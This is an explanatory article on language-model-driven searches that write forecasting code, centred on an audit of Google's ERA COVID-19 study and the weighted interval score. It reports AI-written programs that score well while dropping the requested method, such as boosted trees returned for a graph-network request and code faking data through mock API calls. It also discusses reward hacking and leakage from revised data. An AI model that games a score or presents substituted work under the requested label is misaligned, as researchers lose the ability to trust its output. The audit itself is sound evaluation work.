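# Automated forecasting code that scores well without implementing the requested method

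## How an automated search writes forecasting code and how the code is scored

A forecasting program takes past observations of some quantity, such as weekly hospital admissions or economic growth, and predicts its future values. Statisticians used to write such programs by hand, but since 2025 several research groups have left most of the writing to language models. The model works inside an automated search, a loop in which it repeatedly rewrites a program and a fixed score determines which versions it builds on. The score is a single number that measures how close the program's forecasts came to what happened.

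Often the researchers also tell the search to use a particular statistical approach, the requested method, because they want to test it or reproduce a colleague's model. Adherence is how closely the code follows that method, and a departure is anything the code omits, replaces or adds. The score depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, not on adherence, so a program can earn an excellent score using a different method. Someone who reads that score as evidence for the requested method will then credit the wrong method. Researchers have documented such cases in epidemic forecasting, economic forecasting and the prediction of neural activity.

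### One turn of the loop

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes about the simplest loop that works. Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives a coding assistant a folder with four files: written instructions, a script that holds the forecasting code, an evaluator that runs the script and computes its score, and a log. The assistant may rewrite the script but not the evaluator. One turn goes like this:

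1. The language model reads the instructions, the best script so far and the log of earlier attempts.
2. It writes a changed script.
3. The evaluator runs the new script on the search sample, the data on which candidate programs compete, and returns a score.
4. If the score improves on the best so far, the new script becomes the starting point for the next turn. Otherwise the old script comes back.
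5. The log gains a line with the score and the verdict: keep, discard or crash.

Shin scores single-number forecasts by their root mean squared error (RMSE). The evaluator squares each forecast's error, averages the squares and takes the square root of that average, so a lower score is better. After the search ends, Shin scores the chosen script once more on a holdout, which is data the search had no access to.

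This kind of search is greedy. It keeps only the best program so far and discards every change that does not immediately improve the score, including changes that would have led to an improvement after a second step. Shin adapted the loop from autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Part of its appeal is that it needs little attention. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight and reported 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain, according to Fortune (2026).

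Some rules in such a folder are easier to enforce than others, because written instructions, as Shin puts it, "do not bind an agent the way executable code does." Shin can check mechanically whether the model edited the evaluator, and can count the attempt as a failure if it did. An instruction that forbids, say, higher-order terms has no such check.

### Tree search

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that keeps every program it has tried in a tree. The starting program is the root, and each rewrite is a child of the program it came from. On each turn ERA can pick any program in the tree to rewrite, so when one line of changes stalls, it can go back to a version from hundreds of turns earlier. A greedy loop cannot do that, and neither can beam search, a common alternative that discards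 the unselected candidates at every level.

To pick the next program, ERA uses a variant of a rule called PUCT ("predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees"), which the board-game program AlphaZero made well known. ERA picks the program $u^*$ with the highest value of a two-part sum:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u \in T}\left[\,R(u) + c\,p(u)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(u)}\,\right]$$

Here $T$ is the set of programs so far and $|T|$ is their number. $R(u)$ is the rank of program $u$ by score, scaled from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. The visit count $n(u)$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever the search adds a program anywhere below $u$, and $N$ is the sum of all the visit counts. ERA sets the prior weight $p(u)$ to $1/|T|$ for every program and sets the constant $c$, which controls how much the search explores, to 1. The first term is larger for programs that score well, and the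 second is larger for programs that the search has seldom built on.

In a tree of 1,000 programs that are ten rewrites from the root on average, $N$ is 11,000. The second term is then about 0.05 for a program with no descendants and 0.002 for a program with fifty. One place in the ranking is worth about 0.001, so a program with no descendants can rank about fifty places below a leader with fifty descendants and still match its sum. Late in a run, the search therefore explores among programs that already score near the top.

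A designer could use the prior in this formula to favor programs that follow the instructions, much as AlphaZero uses a neural network to assign higher priors to moves that look promising. ERA's prior is flat, so the formula ranks programs with equal visit counts by score alone.

For COVID-19 forecasting, Aygün and colleagues ran each search to 2,000 programs. Each program took an average of 1.2 minutes to run and required about 3,400 tokens (word fragments) of language model output. A whole search therefore took 40 hours of running time and produced nearly seven million tokens, far more code than anyone would read. The feedback improves results, at least with some models. On an influenza forecasting task, a 128-program search with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an error score of 72.70, against 92.39 for the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding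 scores were 84.56 and 85.03, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

### What ERA asks the language model to write

In one set of COVID-19 experiments, the Google team asked ERA to re-create eight models that other research teams had built. It took the short description that each team had published of its own model, put "Use a" or "Use an" in front, and pasted the result into a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for Python code for a competition and supplies a function for the language model to replace. Slightly simplified, the function looks like this:

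```python
def fit_and_predict_fn(train_x, train_y, test_x, config):
    average = train_y.mean()
    return pd.Series(average, index=test_x.index)
```

`train_x` describes the past observations (which place, which week), `train_y` holds their values, and `test_x` describes the observations to forecast. `config` holds optional settings, and code outside the function chooses among them. The function returns a column of predictions. As written, it predicts the historical average everywhere, so it implements no part of any requested method. The template that Aygün and colleagues printed declares one series of predictions as its output and does not specify how the programs deliver a forecast with several values per week.

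The template includes the method only as a prose description, inserted in two places. The description can be very short, and one of the eight specifies only gradient boosting quantile regression and the kinds of features to use. Another is much more demanding. It requires the program to smooth the hospital data, estimate the virus's reproduction number (how many people each infected person goes on to infect) by Bayesian sampling, and project admissions from that estimate with a renewal equation, which computes new infections from past ones. But the function returns only admissions, so the evaluator cannot check whether the program estimated a reproduction number at all. Checking that requires somebody to read the code. The expert who did this for ERA's COVID-19 programs judged most of them faithful to their descriptions and a few not.

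### Quantile forecasts and the weighted interval score

Public health agencies want to know how uncertain a forecast is, so epidemic forecasters usually submit quantile forecasts, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. For example, a program might forecast next week's hospital admissions in one state with a 10% quantile of 80, a 50% quantile of 100 and a 90% quantile of 130. The 50% quantile is the median, and the other two are the ends of the central 80% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome four times in five.

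The usual score for such forecasts is the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it up from a score for a single interval. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the outcome $y$ with probability $\alpha$, the interval score is

$$IS_{\alpha} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

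where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wide interval costs points for its width. A narrow one risks a penalty that grows with the distance of the miss, and the penalty is steeper for intervals that promise more coverage. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left(w_0\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right), \qquad w_0 = \tfrac{1}{2},\quad w_k = \tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}$$

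Lower is better. Say 140 patients arrive in the example. The interval from 80 to 130 has $\alpha = 0.2$ and a width of 50, and the outcome lies 10 above its upper end, so the interval score is 50 + 10 × 10 = 150. The median is off by 40. With one interval, the WIS is (0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 150) / 1.5 = 23.3. A wider interval would have done better in that week and worse in a calmer one:

| 80% interval (median 100) | Outcome | Interval score | WIS |
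|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 130 | 140 | 150 | 23.3 |
| 60 to 150 | 140 | 90 | 19.3 |
| 80 to 130 | 110 | 50 | 6.7 |
| 60 to 150 | 110 | 90 | 9.3 |

In practice, forecasters report more than three quantiles. The standard set of 23 consists of the median and the endpoints of 11 intervals with nominal coverage from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same 11 intervals and weights. Evaluators average the WIS over places and weeks. The WIS is in the units of the data, so states with many admissions weigh most in that average. Some evaluators therefore also compute the WIS on a logarithmic scale.

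Bracher and colleagues also give an equivalent formula that does without intervals. If $q_\tau$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\tau$, the WIS is the average over all the quantiles of

$$2\,\{\mathbf{1}(y \le q_\tau) - \tau\}\,(q_\tau - y)$$

In the example, the three terms are 12, 40 and 18, and their average is again 23.3. This version shows the inputs to the score, which are the quantiles, their levels and the outcome.

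Suppose one program simulates the epidemic thousands of times with a renewal equation and takes its quantiles from the simulations. Another uses gradient-boosted trees, a general-purpose prediction method that adds up many small decision trees, and contains no model of infection. If both return 80, 100 and 130, both get a WIS of 23.3. If the tree program returns 135 for the top quantile instead, its WIS falls to 20.3. If this forecast were the whole search sample, a greedy loop would then discard the simulation and continue from the tree program, even if the instructions had asked for the renewal equation.

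### What a proper score rewards

The WIS is a proper scoring rule, and statisticians prize this property for good reason. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) states the condition for scores where lower is better. If a forecaster believes that the outcome $Y$ follows the distribution $F$, then no other forecast $G$ may have a better expected score under that belief:

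$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(F,Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_F[S(G,Y)]$$

An improper score can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of a score for yes-or-no events equal to $1 - |p - y|$, where $p$ is the stated probability, $y$ is 1 or 0, and higher is better. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70% chance expects a score of $0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest if they announce 100%. Until the 2018/19 season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) graded teams in its influenza forecasting challenge with an improper variant of the logarithmic score.

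The WIS avoids this, as the quantile formula shows. As a forecaster raises $q_\tau$, the expected penalty changes at the rate $2\{P(Y \le q_\tau) - \tau\}$. This rate is negative when the outcome has less than a $\tau$ chance of falling at or below $q_\tau$, and positive when it has more. The expected penalty is therefore lowest where the chance is exactly $\tau$, so forecasters do best by reporting the quantile they actually believe.

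The guarantee covers only the stated probabilities, not the method that produced them. $F$ and $G$ in the inequality are distributions, and the same distribution can come from an epidemic simulation, a regression or a guess. The WIS uses only the reported quantiles, so two forecasts that agree on all 23 get the same score even if they differ in between. Propriety also concerns expected scores, whereas a search compares actual scores over a limited number of weeks and picks the best of hundreds or thousands of programs. Some of the winner's lead may be luck, which is why researchers want a holdout.

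Two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a broad forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome turns out to be 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, is better for the broad forecast (−9.37 against −9.69, higher being better). The WIS is better for the narrower one (87.8 against 103.9, lower being better) because that forecast's quantiles lie closer to 190. The choice between proper scores can therefore determine which program a search keeps. This matters more now that scores are increasingly used to fit models as well as to grade finished forecasts, a trend that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. An automated search similarly uses a score to select whole programs.

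### Forecast hubs

The human teams that these programs compete against come mostly from forecast hubs, public platforms where teams submit forecasts of the same quantity in a common format. The CDC has supported one for influenza, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed in 2020. The COVID-19 hub takes weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for 52 US states and territories, covering the current week and the next three, at 23 quantiles each, so a complete submission contains 4,784 numbers.

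A hub also combines its teams' submissions into a hub ensemble, typically by taking the median of their values at each quantile level. Teams' errors in different directions partly cancel, and single models seldom beat the ensemble for long. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), the FluSight ensemble ranked second by WIS in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, and only one team's model outperformed it in both seasons. A hub ensemble is therefore a demanding benchmark, and a program that beats it is useful regardless of what method its code implements.

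Hub results provide much less evidence about which methods work. In 2022–23, CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model from Carnegie Mellon University, had a WIS of 0.67 relative to FluSight's simple baseline model. PSI-DICE, a mechanistic model (one that explicitly represents the spread of infection), had 0.70. Ensembles and a machine learning model also beat the baseline that season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* concludes that nobody has yet been able to identify which model characteristics most often go with high performance.

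## COVID-19 admissions: a graph neural network requested, boosted trees returned

Forecast hubs make it hard to compare methods, because the teams also differ in their data, their experience and the hours they put in. An automated search could in principle avoid this problem by having one language model write every program, with the same data and the same score, so that only the requested method varies. Ranking the programs would then rank the methods, but only if each program implements the method requested. The COVID-19 study by Aygün and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2026 after a 2025 preprint, is a good place to check this, because the team gave ERA fifty different requests and then read the code it returned.

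### Fifty requests

The first eight requests were to re-create hub models. Aygün and colleagues picked models that had about three months of submissions covering every forecast horizon and that ERA could reproduce from past hospital admissions alone. Each search had only the short description of the model, the weekly admissions and each state's population as input.

| Hub model | Requested method, in brief | Team's verdict on ERA's code |
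|---|---|---|
| CEPH-Rtrend_covid | Renewal equation with a Bayesian estimate of the reproduction number | Follow |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Quantile regression on recent smoothed admissions, fitted to all states together | Follow |
| CMU-climate_baseline | Quantiles of past years' admissions in the weeks around the same date | Follow + Innovate |
| JHU_CSSE-CSSE_Ensemble | Exponential smoothing for states, recurrent neural networks for regions and the country, weighted by recent error | Follow + Innovate |
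| OHT_JHU-nbxd | Two linked neural networks with gamma-distributed errors | Follow |
| UM-DeepOutbreak | Recurrent neural network, with adaptive conformal inference for the intervals | Follow |
| UMass-ar6_pooled | Linear regression on the last six weeks, with coefficients shared by all states | Follow |
| UMass-gbqr | Gradient-boosted quantile regression | Follow |

The team then paired the eight models in all 28 possible ways. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the best programs from the two earlier searches and explained how they differed. A new search received this explanation and an instruction to combine the best parts of both. (The results section of the paper counts 26 hybrids, while the methods section and the table of verdicts have 28.)

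For the last fourteen requests, the researchers used two other Google systems. Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, supplied ten ideas, and AI co-scientist, which generates and refines research hypotheses, supplied four. The researchers filtered the ideas by hand, and Gemini rewrote them in the same format as the hub descriptions before ERA received them.

Another set of searches ran without a requested method. The resulting program, Google Retrospective, averaged a WIS of 26 over the 2024–25 season, against 29 for the hub ensemble. However, it used data as of May 1, 2025, which may include revisions that the hub teams did not have when they made their forecasts.

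### Three test dates in April

Aygün and colleagues compared all these programs on the same test. The searches scored their candidates on six weekly forecast dates, from February 22 to March 29, 2025. The chosen programs then made forecasts for April 5, 12 and 19, which no search had used. With four horizons and 52 states and territories, each program made 624 forecasts.

Fourteen programs beat the hub ensemble: ten hybrids, two Deep Research ideas, one co-scientist idea and one re-created hub model. The best was the hybrid of CEPH-Rtrend_covid and CMU-climate_baseline, with a WIS of 11.63 against the ensemble's 12.85. Nine of ERA's programs did worse than the hub's simple baseline model.

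The 624 forecasts behind this ranking come from three consecutive weeks, so they are much less informative than 624 independent ones would be. A model that misjudges the trend in early April will probably misjudge it in most states and again a week later. Google Retrospective, which led the ensemble over the season, fell behind it in these weeks with a WIS of 14.39. Aygün and colleagues told a referee that they had picked the test period blindly and that it happened to be a bad one for this program. That is plausible, but it also means that other weeks could have produced a different top fourteen. However, the winning hybrid had already placed second on the six dates used for selection, so its result was probably not just luck.

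### Fifty-one verdicts

The supplement to the paper has a table with one row for each of 51 programs: the fifty requests and one program from the searches without a method. Each row gives a verdict on the code, usually with a brief note. Sorted by where the request came from, the verdicts are:

| Origin of the request | Programs | Follow | Follow + Innovate | Partially Follow | Does not Follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
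| Hub models | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrids of two hub models | 28 | 25 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deep Research | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI co-scientist | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| No method requested | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The last "Follow" entry is empty because that program had no request to follow. The team judged that 45 of the 50 programs with requests followed their instructions, which is a high rate. Four of the five that fell short were written for requests from AI co-scientist, which supplied only four of the 50.

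The fifth is a hybrid of JHU_CSSE-CSSE_Ensemble and OHT_JHU-nbxd. In the main text, Aygün and colleagues write that they verified by hand that the code of all the hybrids contained relevant aspects of both parents. In their note on this hybrid, they mention a hierarchy of state, regional and national models, and weights that depend on recent error, both of which come from the first parent. They mention nothing from the second parent, the pair of linked neural networks.

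### What STGNN-AgACI asked for

Only one program, STGNN-AgACI, has the verdict "Does not Follow". The supplement describes the eight hub models but not the co-scientist ideas, so a reader has to start from the program's name, which stands for two techniques, one for making the forecast and one for putting intervals around it.

STGNN is short for spatio-temporal graph neural network. Such a network treats states as the nodes of a graph and connects those whose epidemics are likely to affect each other, for example because many people travel between them. Each state $i$ has a list of numbers $h_i$ that summarizes its situation. In a common design, every layer of the network updates this list by mixing in the neighbors' lists:

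$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_0 h_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} a_{ij} W_1 h_j\Big)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors, $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are matrices that the network learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. With two layers, information can travel across two connections. Another part of the network handles the sequence of weeks. This design is attractive for epidemic forecasting because a rise in New Jersey's admissions can raise the forecast for New York before New York's own admissions rise.

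AgACI is short for aggregated adaptive conformal inference. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set prediction intervals. If the forecast is 100 and 80% of recent errors were no larger than 25, the 80% interval runs from 75 to 125. This gives the right coverage as long as future errors resemble past ones. In an epidemic they often don't, because errors grow when a wave begins.

Adaptive conformal inference is a correction for this. Suppose an interval should miss the outcome with probability $\alpha$. The procedure builds it with a working value $\alpha_t$ instead and changes that value after every outcome:

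$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ is a step size. For an 80% interval, $\alpha = 0.2$. If $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working value from 0.20 to 0.16, so the next interval widens to cover 84% of past errors. A hit instead raises the value from 0.20 to 0.21, and the interval narrows slightly. One miss and four hits cancel out exactly, which is the ratio intended for an 80% interval.

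The long-run guarantee takes only one line of algebra. Adding up the updates over $T$ outcomes and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working value stays within or close to the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the interval is infinitely wide and never misses, so the value rises. Above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the value falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows, and the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ however the epidemic behaves.

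The remaining difficulty is choosing the step size $\gamma$. A large step makes the intervals adapt quickly but jump around, while a small one makes them adapt slowly to a new wave. The aggregated version avoids choosing a single step size by running several copies with different ones and combining their intervals, giving more weight to the copies that have performed well recently.

### What came back

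ERA's program contains neither technique. According to the note by Aygün and colleagues, it is an autoregressive quantile regression built with LightGBM, a common implementation of gradient-boosted trees, and it replaces the AgACI stage with simpler post-processing. Autoregressive means that the program predicts admissions from earlier admissions. LightGBM fits each new tree to reduce the error left by the previous trees, which quantile regression measures with the quantile penalty behind the WIS.

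The ranking chart for the test shows STGNN-AgACI ahead of the hub ensemble, and two of the other co-scientist programs, MAPS and HGPC, behind the ensemble. Exactly one co-scientist program beat the ensemble, so the fourth, HQE, must have ranked behind it too. STGNN-AgACI's WIS must lie between 11.63, the best in the field, and the ensemble's 12.85, so it beat the ensemble by less than 10%.

ERA failed to follow only one of the fifty requests, and that request was the only co-scientist idea among the fourteen winners. The main text does not mention this. Aygün and colleagues count the program among their 14 successful strategies and describe the ideas from Deep Research and AI co-scientist as "novel forecasting ideas which were then implemented using ERA." The program behind the bar labeled STGNN-AgACI used boosted trees with simple post-processing, and its lead over the ensemble is real,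 though limited to three weeks. But a reader who sees that label will naturally conclude that a graph neural network with adaptive intervals can beat the ensemble, which the study did not test.

The idea could still have helped, for instance by suggesting useful input features. Finding out would require comparing repeated searches with and without it, because a single program cannot show whether the idea helped.

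ERA could probably have written the graph neural network. Under the same conditions, it wrote both neural networks of OHT_JHU-nbxd, a recurrent network for UM-DeepOutbreak, and a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) for one of the Deep Research ideas. Another Deep Research program, CSTGT, uses a graph, though the note describes it as simplified and static.

Leaving out the interval stage would also have had little effect on the test score. Adaptive conformal inference could update its working value only twice between the first and last of the three dates. With the step size from the example, two misses in a row would turn an 80% interval into an 88% one. The technique is meant for longer periods with changing conditions.

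### MAPS, HGPC and HQE

The other three co-scientist programs kept more of what the ideas called for, and all three received "Partially Follow."

MAPS was supposed to be a three-stage ensemble with four kinds of core model: a graph neural network, a temporal convolutional network (which slides learned filters along the series), Gaussian process regression (which infers a smooth curve and its uncertainty) and a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network). The program has the three stages but replaces all four core models with LightGBM models that use engineered input features. This substitution matters more in an ensemble than elsewhere because combining models helps when they make different mistakes. Several LightGBM models trained on the same admissions are likely to make more similar mistakes than a Gaussian process and a neural network would.

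HGPC also replaces what the note calls complex stages with engineered features, leaving LightGBM quantile regression. It seems very similar to STGNN-AgACI, and Aygün and colleagues do not explain why one of them partially follows its request and the other does not.

HQE came closest. The idea was to train several base models, use a second model to learn how to combine their predictions, and adjust the final quantiles with a conformal step. The program does all three. The suggested base models included Prophet and TBATS, two established forecasting models that split a series into components such as trend and season, to add variety. ERA used several LightGBM models instead. It also wrote its own conformal step rather than calling MAPIE, a Python library. The note lists both changes together. Writing a new conformal step leaves the method unchanged if the step is correct, but replacing Prophet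 and TBATS removes the variety they were meant to provide.

All four co-scientist requests therefore produced LightGBM models. The ranking chart lists these models under names that suggest four different approaches, but their scores differ largely because of input features and processing steps.

### A request that ERA followed

CEPH-Rtrend_covid was at least as demanding, and here the code does match the label. The description asks for a chain of steps:

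1. Filter out fast fluctuations in the weekly admissions and interpolate them to daily values.
2. Estimate the reproduction number $R_t$ with Metropolis-Hastings sampling, starting from a prior based on the COVID-19 literature. The sampler repeatedly proposes a slightly different $R_t$, always accepts it if it is more probable given the data, and sometimes accepts it if it is less probable. The accepted values together approximate the probability distribution of $R_t$.
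3. Extend the recent $R_t$ into the coming weeks, with a drift term proportional to current incidence.
4. Compute future admissions from the renewal equation.

In its usual form, the renewal equation is

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{s \ge 1} w_s\, I_{t-s}$$

where $I_t$ is the number of new cases on day $t$ and $w_s$ is the share of transmission that happens $s$ days after a person becomes infected. If the weighted sum of past cases is 100 and $R_t$ is 1.1, the model expects 110 new cases. Repeating the calculation for many sampled values of $R_t$ produces a spread of forecasts, and the quantiles come from that spread.

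Aygün and colleagues found the filter, the interpolation, the sampling, the renewal equation and the drift term in ERA's code. Their note leaves out only the prior. The program also outperformed the CEPH team's own submissions, as did six of the eight re-creations.

The two programs that did worse than the originals were JHU_CSSE-CSSE_Ensemble and OHT_JHU-nbxd. OHT_JHU-nbxd is one of the most faithful programs in the table, with both networks, the gamma distribution and the median over an ensemble. Aygün and colleagues attribute the shortfall to external data that the original models used and ERA lacked. This is a little odd, since they had selected models that did not need external data. A program in this study could therefore do worse than the original despite following its description closely, and could beat the hub ensemble while ignoring its description.

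### How strict was the grading?

The table does not define its four verdicts, but judging from the notes, the standard seems to have been lenient.

The clearest examples are programs with invented inputs. One Deep Research idea, GenomiWastewaterFusion, is named for genomic and wastewater data. ERA had neither, and according to the note the program "uses mock API calls," meaning that it imitates requests to an outside data service. It received the verdict "Follow," as did BehavioralSensing, which simulates its external data, and CSTGT, which makes up a feature for public health policy. The reason to add wastewater measurements to a forecast is that they contain information about infections, which simulated measurements do not. The verdicts are defensible only in a narrow sense, because the code may have the requested structure and ERA could not have obtained the data.

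UM-DeepOutbreak is a subtler case. Its description specifies adaptive conformal inference, but according to the note on ERA's version, the code uses ordinary split conformal prediction with errors from a recent time window. Using recent errors makes the intervals somewhat responsive, but the note does not mention the feedback rule that defines the adaptive method. The team recorded a simpler interval stage as an omission for STGNN-AgACI, but a similar simplification did not affect the verdict for UM-DeepOutbreak.

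Neural networks tended to disappear from the hybrids. The hybrid of CMU-TimeSeries and OHT_JHU-nbxd is an ensemble of linear quantile regressions. Three others use LightGBM, although each had a neural network as one parent and neither parent's description called for boosted trees. These are the hybrids of CMU-TimeSeries with UM-DeepOutbreak and of CMU-climate_baseline with each of the two neural models. All four have the verdict "Follow." There is a good argument for this verdict, since the instruction was to combine the best parts of two programs, and a search that drops the network but keeps, say, its calibration step has arguably done that. But the instruction is so loose that it is hard to see what would count as failing to follow it.

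This affects the paper's conclusions about which methods work. Aygün and colleagues describe the hybrid of CEPH-Rtrend_covid and UMass-ar6_pooled as based on the theory of disease spread. In their note on its code, they mention only simulation from a normal distribution on a transformed scale, not a reproduction number or a renewal equation. The code may include both, but the published evidence doesn't show that it does. In the hybrid with OHT_JHU-nbxd, the reproduction number became a set of lagged differences and ratios, which any regression on past admissions might include. The paper's account of another successful type of hybrid, UMass-gbqr with CMU-climate_baseline, is better supported. According to the note, that program feeds seasonal statistics into LightGBM, much as the main text describes.

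A stricter reader could move seven programs out of the "Follow" column: the three with invented inputs, UM-DeepOutbreak, and the three hybrids whose boosted trees came from neither parent. Then 38 of 50 programs would have followed their requests instead of 45. That is still a clear majority, but departures would no longer seem confined almost entirely to AI co-scientist.

Nine rows have no note at all, so readers cannot redo the exercise for them. One of the nine is the winning hybrid.

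### What the referees asked

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies with the paper. None of the nine referees, four of whom were co-reviewers, questioned a verdict in the adherence table or asked about STGNN-AgACI.

Two referees raised related concerns. Referee 3 wrote that the evolved programs were hard to understand and validate, and that the paper barely discussed failures. Aygün and colleagues replied that the code is plain Python that anyone can read and run, and said they had added a section on limitations and failure modes. The discussion in the revised preprint has no such section. Referee 5 raised reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by some unintended route. Aygün and colleagues agreed that this was a risk. They said that people must read the code, as they had done for the examples in the paper, and that the search must never use the test data.

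STGNN-AgACI had both protections, a holdout and a reading of the code. The holdout could not reveal the departure from the requested method because the forecasts were good. Reading the code revealed it, and the team recorded the finding accurately in the supplement. However, they did not carry it over to the ranking and the count of 14 strategies, where it would have changed the meaning of the result.

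Referee 7, the domain expert, was the only one to examine the COVID-19 experiment in detail. The referee noted that in some phases of the epidemic a program can score well by predicting a low, constant number with narrow intervals, and asked to see the forecasts. The concern fits the test period. The ensemble's WIS, which is in units of admissions, was 12.85 in April against 29 for the season, so these were probably quiet weeks. The authors added plots and argued that their programs tracked nonlinear changes better than the ensemble. After seeing the plots, the referee described the winning hybrid's forecasts as apparently linear but very effective, and thought their main advantage was narrower intervals that still usually contained the outcome. The referee also learned that the original chart had left out the programs below the baseline, and asked for the full version, which is now in the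 supplement.

Aygün and colleagues told Referee 3 that repeated runs were highly reproducible, including in how well the code followed the requested method, and cited the COVID-19 table as one of two that assess the repeated runs. The published version of that table has only one row per method, so it does not support the claim. The other table, for a genomics task, covers three runs each of 11 methods, and the runs for a method sometimes disagree. For LIGER, two runs followed the description and the third replaced it with a different technique. One of the three Scanorama runs also replaced the requested method. Another search might therefore have kept the graph network for STGNN-AgACI or dropped the renewal equation for CEPH-Rtrend_covid.

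The verdicts also come from the people who built ERA. The table doesn't show how many of them rated each program or whether they knew its score at the time. If two or more outsiders rated the programs using written definitions, without seeing the scores, one could at least measure how often they agree. Repeating the searches is harder. In the second round of review, Referee 6 objected that the released code contained only a generic version of the tree search, without the prompts, the scoring code or the components for making hybrids. Google has since published a reference implementation and the best programs for each problem, but it has released the full search tree for only one representative run per problem.

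## Accuracy gains that came from the test: revised data and unfinished fitting

Besides the misleading label on STGNN-AgACI, the COVID-19 study has a broader problem: it is unclear whether any of the programs would forecast as well in actual use as they did in the test. A program can follow its instructions exactly and still score higher than others because something in the test favored it. Reading the code will not reveal this, since the fault lies in the data or the scoring procedure. The problem came from data revisions in the COVID-19 study and from parameters that the search had not finished fitting in FluZoo, a smaller influenza study.

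### How hospital counts change after the forecast

The first published count of a week's hospital admissions is provisional, and it changes as some hospitals report late and others reclassify patients. Hub teams have to forecast from the provisional counts. A researcher who repeats the exercise after the season can download the corrected counts, and a program that uses them has better information than the teams had.

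Suppose that 140 patients entered a state's hospitals last week but the first report includes only 100. A simple program uses the latest count as its median and sets the ends of its 80% interval at 80% and 130% of that count. With the first report, it forecasts 80, 100 and 130 for this week. If this week's count is again 140, its WIS is 23.3, as in the earlier example. With the corrected report, the same program forecasts 112, 140 and 182, and its WIS improves to 4.7 solely because the input changed.

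Google Retrospective, the entry that beat the hub ensemble over the 2024–25 season, had this advantage. It was a series of programs, because Aygün and colleagues ran a new search for every two weeks of the season, 14 in all. Each search scored its candidate programs on six weekly forecast dates, and the best program then forecast the next three. All 14 searches used the data snapshot of May 1, 2025, "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast" (methods section).

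A holdout does not protect against this, because the program receives the corrected counts as ordinary input in both the holdout and the search sample.

### Sorting the forecasts by size of revision

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) checked how much this mattered, using forecasts they obtained from the Google team. Johannes Bracher was the first author of the paper on the weighted interval score, and Sebastian Funk models infectious diseases at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. For each of 1,430 state-weeks (one state or territory on one forecast date), they compared the latest count available at the time with the final value of the same count.

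Over all state-weeks, the mean WIS was 29.1 for the hub ensemble and 25.9 for Google Retrospective, a gain of 11%. Bracher and Funk picked out the nine state-weeks with the largest revisions in number of admissions, where the ensemble averaged 189 and Google Retrospective 88. That difference of 101 points over nine state-weeks adds up to about 900 points, or 20% of the season's total difference of about 4,600 (3.2 points over 1,430 state-weeks). A single forecast date, December 28, 2024, accounts for 28% of the gain. Google Retrospective's mean WIS on that date was 49, and the ensemble's was 73. Counts from the holiday period are especially prone to revision.

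These extreme cases don't explain all of Google Retrospective's lead, which would still be about 9% without the nine state-weeks. Sorting all the state-weeks by percentage revision is more informative. The relative WIS in the table is Google Retrospective's mean WIS divided by the ensemble's, so values below 1 favor Google Retrospective.

| Revision of the latest count | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS | Relative WIS, this row and those above |
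|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Where the counts hardly changed, the two performed equally well. Where the counts changed by more than a quarter, Google Retrospective led by 31%. Judging by the ratios, this last row accounts for roughly half of the gain, though it contains less than a fifth of the state-weeks.

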